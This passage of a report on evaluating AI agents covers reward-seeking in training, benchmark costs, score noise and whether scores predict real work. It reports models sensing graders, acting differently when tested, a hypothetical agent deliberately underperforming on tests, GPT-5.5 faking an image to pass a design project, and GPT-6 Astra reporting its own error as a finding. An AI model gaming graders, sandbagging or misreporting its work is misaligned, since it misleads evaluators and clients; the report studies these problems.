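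Weaker evidence of the same tendency comes from newer models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such awareness need not affect what a model does, but Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

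### What variety selects for

More varied training is the usual remedy for narrow skills, but *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it also makes reward-seeking more likely.

To see how this could happen, suppose a developer divides 10,000 training attempts equally among ten environments. Training can then reinforce a trick that works in only one environment up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can reinforce such a trick at most ten times. The habit of asking what the grader will check may be rewarded in all 10,000 attempts in either case, so its advantage over the local trick grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000.

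*Physics of RL* explores the hypothesis with a toy model. In this model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win out, however rare it is at the start. Each tenfold fall in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. A toy model can show that the argument is coherent, but not how much variety real training would need. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test the hypothesis on real models.

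Variety should also favour good habits, such as reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work, since these pay off in almost every environment. Such habits are hard to tell apart from reward-seeking by testing in held-out environments, because both raise the score.

How much this weakens a score depends on what the test measures. In a multiplication test with an exact checker, a model can score well only by finding the right products, so a high score still shows that it can multiply. If the grader has gaps, a model that is good at guessing what the grader checks will get more failed work accepted, and its score will overstate its ability. The problem is worst for tests of how a model chooses to behave. In the promise experiment, copies of the same late version kept their promises in 13% or 91% of episodes, depending on what they had learned about the grader, so a tester who saw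 only the 91% result would conclude that the model was honest.

More training of the same kind may not correct this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* warns that penalising a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may teach it only that graders now penalise that behaviour. A tester can learn more by keeping the task the same and changing the cues about what the grader rewards. The change has to be subtle, because models sometimes recognise the contrast as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 was told that a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, it treated the conflict as a test and followed the user.

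### How well the defences work

Private environments prevent a developer from training on the test tasks, but not from practicing on similar ones. The same was true of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation has since made similar tasks harder to produce by publishing fewer examples. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most of ARC-AGI-3's games are private.

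The foundation also concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from the public examples, as they do in ARC-AGI-3. A developer who generates imitations of the public games will then miss much of what the private ones require, but can respond by generating a wider range of games. Testers also have no standard measure of how different two environments are, because research on this is still at an early stage.

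Readers could interpret the scores better if developers disclosed whether they trained their models on the test's public tasks or on generated tasks in the same format, and roughly how many they used. But companies have commercial reasons not to publish this. Barber and Denain found that some build their own environments partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The firms that sell environments can't provide this information either, because they often don't know how their customers use the environments, and they may sell the same one to several competing developers.

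Evaluators who don't sell environments avoid a conflict of interest. A firm that publishes a benchmark and also sells training environments benefits when its customers' scores rise, and it knows better than anyone which practice tasks would raise them. Keeping the two businesses apart may be difficult. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best builders of training tasks are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". Even an independent evaluator has to rely on the developer's word about what most commercial models practised on. With an open model such as Olmo 3, anyone can run the same test on the versions from before and after reinforcement learning and see what changed.

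## What it costs to build, run and repeat a test

An outside evaluator who wants to check a developer's claims needs tasks the developer has not trained on, a grader agents can't easily fool, and enough computing power to run the agents. All three cost more for an interactive test than for a list of questions, and the evaluator must pay for computing again with every new model.

### Building the tasks

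People in the industry told Barber and Denain in early 2026 that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. At the usual prices, a set of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would cost between $100,000 and $1 million.

The environment costs extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the office messaging program Slack, at around $300,000. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 environment used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

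Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive use, which a tester would need to keep purchased tasks out of developers' training. Supervision is also expensive. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks is easier than managing them and checking their work, and a researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to write the tasks.

These prices come from a small number of interviews, mostly about training. Investors were still interested in the business in the autumn. Plato, a San Francisco company that builds simulated workplaces for agents, raised $16 million (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

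### A game studio and its testers

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation's game studio made its games. A developer first wrote a description of the game for colleagues to review before any programming began. The developer then built a prototype, tried it on the team and sent it to outside testers. Developers got the most done when they had three or four games under way at once, and they often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it.

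The studio abandoned Unity, a commercial game engine, because it was too slow, and wrote its own engine that can run 1,000 frames per second. The speed helped with automatic checks, which pressed random buttons up to a million times to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck.

Outside testing took place three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. If each of the 486 participants attended one session, their fees came to between $56,000 and $68,000. Bonuses added at most $14,500, the total if all 2,893 attempts had succeeded. These sums leave out the studio's wages, which were probably a larger expense.

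### Few expensive tasks or many cheap ones

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that it is not wasteful to pay $2,000 for a task, even though a program can generate one for almost nothing, because a developer may spend a similar amount on the computing needed to train on it. They expected that within a year the transcript of a single attempt would reach about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Grok 4 at the time, an attempt would cost $7.50. The 64 attempts at a task in one training run would cost $480, and using the task in five runs would cost $2,400.

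Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks, so it would benefit if developers agreed with them. Their estimate also values computing at the price customers pay. They argue that a developer could have sold the same computing to customers, but a developer with spare capacity gives up less revenue. If an attempt costs a fifth of the customer price, the total falls from $2,400 to $480.

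The calculation shows that a bad task can waste a lot of computing, but generated tasks aren't necessarily bad. RLVE's generated environments, for example, improved models' results on held-out problems, though someone still has to be paid to design each new game mechanic. Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower.

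The same reasoning applies to tests that are run on many models. If 100 models each attempt a task five times at $7.50 per attempt, the attempts cost $3,750 in total. An extra few hundred dollars for a sound grader is then a small part of the total cost.

### The bill for one model

ARC Prize published the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. The run that scored 62.7% with the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. The run that scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Human testers cost roughly $13 per attempted game, plus the $5 bonus if they solved it. Ten people who all solved a game would have cost about $178, roughly half the per-game cost of the cheaper run.

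| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Setting reasoning to the maximum made the runs cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, while one that doesn't keeps adding charges for processing the screen and its notes. ARC Prize ran six settings with each harness, and the twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, several times what the foundation paid its human testers over the whole development of the benchmark.

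### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most agent tests are much cheaper per episode. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and customer service. They ran 21,730 episodes for about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each.

Costs vary widely around the average. On Online Mind2Web, a test of 300 web tasks, GPT-5 with one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the leaderboard's costs for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The median run cost $163 and the most expensive cost $1,600. The cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32.

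However, some of these figures are too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the leaderboard's software had counted model calls twice in 70 of 134 runs. It logged each call in both a wrapper program and the program that contacted the model, then added the two records together. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Since only some runs are affected, halving every figure would not fix the comparison. The ninefold difference on Online Mind2Web could be from about fivefold to eighteenfold, depending on which of the two runs, if either, was double-counted.

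A later comparison, Exgentic, cost $22,000 and found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Tests that resemble research cost even more. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Evaluating one agent costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for a language model to grade the work.

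### Cheaper tokens, longer episodes

Model prices fall quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release. But episodes have become longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that transcripts were growing fivefold each year. If the price per token falls by 80% while the transcript becomes five times as long, an episode costs the same as before.

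Repeating an old test on an old model becomes cheaper over time, but testing the newest model on the newest tasks may not. Erdil and colleagues give a length of about 20,000 tokens for an attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task. At $15 per million tokens, 500 attempts of that length cost $150. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, they would cost $3,750.

### Why few tasks give an uncertain score

An evaluator who has paid for one run still doesn't know how much the score would change with different tasks, another run or another computer. The first of these uncertainties is the easiest to calculate. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the tester cares about, the standard error is

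√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 50% on 55 tasks, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±13 points. With 500 tasks, the interval shrinks to about ±4 points. The formula is for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial scores, which usually vary less, so its interval at a score of 50% would be no wider than the formula gives.

Running the same tasks again does little to help. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance on half of all possible tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. A sample of 55 may by luck contain too many of the tasks it is good at, and every rerun will then use the same lucky sample. With k runs of each task, the standard error is

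√((B + W/k)/n),

where B is the variance in the agent's chance of success from task to task and W is the average variance between attempts at one task. Here B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. One run gives a standard error of 6.7 points, ten runs give 5.5, and no number of runs can bring it below 5.4. Using 110 tasks once each brings it down to 4.8 points at a fifth of the running cost of ten runs. The extra tasks have to be built, though, and at $2,000 each another 55 would cost $110,000.

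### The same agent on another day

Reruns help measure the agent's own inconsistency. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two settings for randomness. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

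The variation remained at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose the most probable next token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can change which token ranks highest. Two runs of one model on a Django task were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to the right file but failed because it put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched more widely and succeeded.

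Longer tasks give repeated runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications. In one of three runs of such a task, an agent earned no points, while in another it completed the first stage before getting stuck.

To tell whether one agent is really better than another on the same tasks, a tester needs roughly

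runs per agent = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)².

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference requires 36. At the leaderboard's median of $3.26 per task, nine runs of 500 tasks cost about $14,700 and 36 cost about $58,700. The true costs could be half as much because of the double counting.

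Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, which would matter to someone who can check the results and try again. It solved only 15.5% all five times, which would matter to someone who lets the agent work unsupervised.

### When the computer changes the score

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six resource settings, from a limit of exactly the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the recommended amount.

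Under the strictest limit, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its resource allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to solve the task. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6, because the extra resources made new solutions possible. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing many standard software packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, while a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can still finish.

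The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic replicated the main result on several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends being sceptical of differences under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their equipment.

Averaging over many runs on the same machine does not remove this error, because a tight memory limit affects every run. Running the test on different days can help with temporary problems, such as slow servers. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though it did not measure by how much.

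Sometimes part of a test does not run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks to evaluate o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Keeping a test running

Interactive tests need more equipment than question sets, and the equipment differs from test to test. OSWorld can need more than 20 gigabytes of memory per agent. WebArena's developers recommend running its tasks one after another because the tasks share one set of websites, which is slow to reset. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, call the work of connecting an agent to each new benchmark an "integration tax", and propose a common interface so that a benchmark's developers would do this work only once. Kapoor and colleagues had already built shared software that cut the time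 to set up a benchmark from as much as a week to hours.

Shared software needs maintenance too, and its faults can affect many results at once. Liu found that the leaderboard's general-purpose agent often ended customer-service conversations in a way that never triggered the grader. The grader had scored only 51% of the agent's episodes, and the rest counted as failures. Scoring those episodes raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 tasks Liu examined and closed a 13-point gap with a specialised agent. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and added warnings within five weeks, but had not corrected the figures by early November.

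Updates can introduce new errors. When Liu regraded old episodes from τ²-bench, another customer-service test, with a newer version of its grader, four sets of results fell by 59 to 82 points. The program had misread how the episodes were recorded and left out some of the tools, but it still produced a score. A replacement benchmark can need repairs too. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

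### Who can afford it

Hugging Face calculates that running every combination on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost about $171,000. These sums are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model, but Hugging Face argues that many universities, journalists and even government safety institutes cannot afford them. The leaderboard relied on grants, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its models, so an independent evaluator may depend on the companies it evaluates.

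Sharing complete records lets researchers learn more from tests that have already been paid for. Liu found all the errors described here in published files, without running any agents. Hugging Face promotes a common format for such records and helps to host them.

Testers can also use fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails does not help rank them. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings, but predictions of agents' full scores were much less reliable. The method also discards tasks that no current agent can do, which are the ones that would reveal a breakthrough. By comparison, Hugging Face reports that some static benchmarks can be run with 100 to 200 times less computing and still give nearly the same ranking.

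### What a spending limit does to a score

Stopping agents early is the cheapest way to control costs, but it can change what the test measures. ARC-AGI-3's cutoff at five times the human number of actions hardly affects its scores, because its formula already gives slow play so little credit. On a test that only records success or failure, the same rule could give an agent zero instead of full marks for a task it would have completed later. If an agent would eventually complete 80% of tasks but needs more than the limit for half of those, it will score 40%. Time limits can have the same effect, as they did on Terminal-Bench.

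Spending more does not guarantee a higher score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 cases, and the higher setting gave no improvement in 21 of them. They plot accuracy against cost to show which agent does best at each price. A limited budget can leave gaps in such a chart. Claude Opus 4.1 has no result on Online Mind2Web because Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the run would cost about $20,000.

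## What a high score does and does not predict

An evaluator with sound tasks, a reliable grader and enough repeated runs can measure how often an agent succeeds at the kinds of task in a test. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent could answer a company's customers or design a bathroom. How well the score predicts that depends on how the test tasks differ from the actual work.

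### Work that fits in a test

Builders can turn work into a repeatable test only if they can simulate the setting, reset it after each attempt and grade the result. They leave out work that doesn't meet all three conditions, so the remaining tasks are not a random sample of the work people do.

Suppose a simulated help desk sends an agent clear requests 90% of the time and vague ones 10% of the time, while real customers send equal numbers of both. The agent resolves 95% of clear requests and 30% of vague ones. It scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5% in the simulation but resolves only 62.5% of real requests. A tester who knows the real mix can correct for the difference. If the simulator never sends a vague request, the agent scores 95%, and the tester can't correct the score even with more runs, because none of them measure how the agent handles vague requests.

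In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of what their benchmark of 240 freelance projects leaves out. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excluded physical work, teamwork, open-ended contracts, and anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. This left 43 categories, and the finished benchmark covers 23.

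Mazeika and colleagues also left out content-writing projects because AI could already do many of them. A low score on the index may therefore understate how much freelance work models can do.

The projects that remain are simpler than the original jobs in some ways. The prompt includes an instruction not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer could write to the client. Half the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100, but each ends when the agent hands over its files. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the building would be cheap to maintain or the advertisement would bring in customers.

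Quality is also hard to grade automatically. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed marking schemes were often inadequate, because a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. They used human graders instead, which is impractical for every episode in most environments.

Tests that involve other people or agents are less developed. Li and colleagues conclude that existing environments are poorly suited to several agents working together, and that researchers have done little to measure how faithfully environments imitate real settings. Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent can reach its goal by confusing the person it deals with, which is a different skill from cooperating openly.

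ARC-AGI-3's games are easy to simulate, reset and grade. ARC Prize describes their mechanics and goals as "deterministic, closed-ended", meaning that the same move in the same position always has the same effect and every level has a definite end. It also says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It said at launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

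### A measure that covers every environment

In theory, a test could avoid this selection by including every environment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

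There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, and because these have more weight, reasoning this way raises its score.

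The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with thousands of interacting parts is complex, but it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

A specialist scores very low under this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, performed superbly in one fairly complex environment but would have been useless in almost all others. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would rank below a crude program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one, because the measure gives simple environments much more weight. A perfect result in a 30-bit environment adds 2⁻³⁰, or about one billionth, to the total. A score of just 0.01 in a 10-bit environment adds 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰, or about one hundred-thousandth, which is roughly 10,000 times as much.

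Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, but some shorter programs may run forever, and no general method can identify all of those. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure only asymptotically computable: a computer can approach the true value but never reach it in a finite time. They add that this makes a practical test difficult to build.

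The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 10, any environment's weight could change by a factor of up to 1,024. The change in K hardly matters for an environment that takes a million bits to describe, but the simplest environments make up most of the score. Legg and Hutter expect the fixed number of bits to be small for reasonable languages.

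Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In practice, the weighting would also make paid work count for almost nothing in the total, because a task such as designing a building takes far more bits to describe than a simple guessing game. An employer would want nearly the opposite weights.

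### Every test chooses its weights

A real test computes a finite version of the same sum. A benchmark that averages 25 tasks gives each a weight of 1/25 and every other task a weight of zero. The builders chose these weights, even if they never thought about them.

The Remote Labor Index shows how the choice of weights can change a score and even reverse a ranking. Its main score counts every project equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also added up what clients had paid for the projects each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858). Those two agents completed only four or five projects each, so neither ranking is reliable.

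Some benchmark builders are open about how they weight different fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology. They left out government and real estate because they expect AI to have its greatest effect elsewhere, and they criticise tests that choose fields by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark, but they describe it in their headline as bad at software engineering. A software company would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

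One model can score higher than another overall on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index but lower on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Puzzle games and freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives each agent a client's brief and any files that came with it. Human graders then compare the agent's work with a professional's work on the same project. The agent succeeds if a majority of graders decide that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief as well as the professional's did. Pairs of graders agreed on 94.4% of verdicts in the original study.

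When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of that name and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If these figures cover all 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 projects to 99 in about a year, and Astra completed 50.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hidden but exact | Stated but partly a matter of taste |
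| What the agent works with | A coloured grid and a few actions | Professional software and many types of file |
| Grader | The game | People |
| Human comparison | Members of the public | A paid specialist in each field |
| Credit for unfinished work | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% (62.7% with the standard harness) | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% with the standard harness | 41.3% |

Astra's two scores measure different things, so they don't show that success at ARC-AGI-3 is a poor predictor of success at real work. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns something new, while the index also requires skills that professionals spent years acquiring. Most of the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 could probably not model a ring in three dimensions or compose a soundtrack, so a person who played the games perfectly might also fail most of the freelance projects.

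The index also gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. Suppose each project has ten parts, and a client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. An agent that gets each part right 85% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 20% of projects. At 92% per part, it will complete 43%. Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore differ only modestly in reliability on each part even though one completes twice as many projects.

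Testing conditions matter here as they did on ARC-AGI-3. In the original study, the average attempt cost $2.34, and agents using the main computer-use harness had an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 2026 test that gave each of three models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects. The Center found that the critic helped, but it is unclear from the published scores how much of the rise from 2.5% came from better models and how much from better conditions.

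Even if the two tests had identical rules, a researcher could not tell from one model's results whether one score predicts the other. That requires testing many models and checking whether those that do better on one test also do better on the other.

### How well one score predicts another

Anthropic's table allows a small version of this check, because it gives Remote Labor Index scores for four models along with their scores on other benchmarks. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

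ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The four models are Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, in order of their scores on the index.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 1.0 |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robots) | 1.0 |
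| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 0.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (desktop software) | 0.8 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work, rubric score) | 0.4 |

Strangely, the robot simulator matches the freelance ranking perfectly, while a test of office-style knowledge work matches it least well. The most likely explanation is that four models are far too few for a reliable comparison. Two random rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 21.3% and 20.8% on the index, a difference of one project out of 240. If they swapped places, AutomationBench's correlation would fall to 0.8 and FrontierSWE's would rise to 1.0.

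Scores on different tests also improve by very different amounts, so a modest gain on one can accompany a large gain on another. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the OSWorld score rose from 83.5% to 89.3%, while the share of freelance projects completed rose from 17.9% to 41.3%.

Comparing many generations of models would give a bigger sample but a misleading result. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will look closely related over several years, even if the tests measure separate abilities. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, as is checking whether a model that scores unusually high on one test for its release date also does so on the other.

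The Center for AI Safety compared automatic and human verdicts on the same work. It built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge until the success rate for four earlier models matched the rate from human verdicts, about 3.3% overall, then applied the judge to two newer models.

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
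|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90, but overstated the two new models' success by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to open the 3D model to notice this. A score that predicts which agent is better may therefore be a poor guide to how often a client would accept its work, especially for agents newer than those used to check the score.

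The time a task takes people is another possible predictor of a model's success. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for models, which holds reasonably well for programming. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models failed at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A model's time horizon in programming therefore does not predict how long a design project it can handle.

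### Eleven tasks from one office

Epoch AI took a more direct approach by testing whether models could do its own staff's work. It tried six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. A model can therefore meet most of the requirements without completing any task to an acceptable standard.

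The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after studying many of Epoch AI's graphics. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave other models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than as its own mistake. A grader that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this mistake.

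*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later trial that included newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. This is evidence that a high rank on a broad index does not guarantee acceptable work in a particular job.

Eleven tasks from one small research organisation are a limited sample. If they were a random sample of its work, a model that failed all of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 24%. They were not quite random, because Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 usually did well enough on the first try. As with content writing on the Remote Labor Index, removing tasks that models can already do makes the remaining work look harder to automate than the whole job.

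### When the agent recognises a test

Everything so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Models often recognise tests, as Højmark and colleagues found with GPT-5.5. Some tests make this easy. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, agents are told which file types the evaluation platform can display.

An agent that recognises a test could do better or worse on it than it would for an ordinary user. It might check its work more carefully because it expects to be graded, or it might hold back, for instance because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. Suppose an agent can complete 80% of a set of tasks but deliberately fails half of those it could complete when it recognises them as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tasks as tests, it will score 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%.

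A tester can look for such effects by placing the same task in a setting that looks like ordinary use and comparing the results. This is harder for an environment than for a written question, because the agent can explore and may find signs of a test, such as invented names or an empty inbox or calendar.

### What a narrow test is good for

A test can be useful without predicting everything. If a company wants an agent to make one kind of chart, it can test the agent on that kind of chart. Epoch AI did this with the task it dropped, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The sampling problem is small because the test tasks are almost the same as the real ones.

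A success can also disprove a general claim about what AI cannot do. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out the rules of a game without instructions, using fewer moves than people typically need. That remains true even if the model fails at most freelance work.

A failure is informative when the agent had a fair chance to succeed. Otherwise, a low score may reflect a missing tool or a short time limit, as some early scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflected lost memory. The Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, professional software and high budgets, which rules out several such explanations, so GPT-5.5's failure on about 94% of the projects is good evidence of a real weakness. The graders' verdicts also seem trustworthy, at least for the original models, because two of the researchers rechecked one random comparison from each of 50 projects and found no acceptable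 work that the graders had rejected.

Developers can also use the failures to see what to fix. In the 2025 study, graders judged 45.6% of the agents' deliverables poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when it involved sound, images or three-dimensional models. The Center later added a critic, which addresses part of this problem by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the work with the brief.
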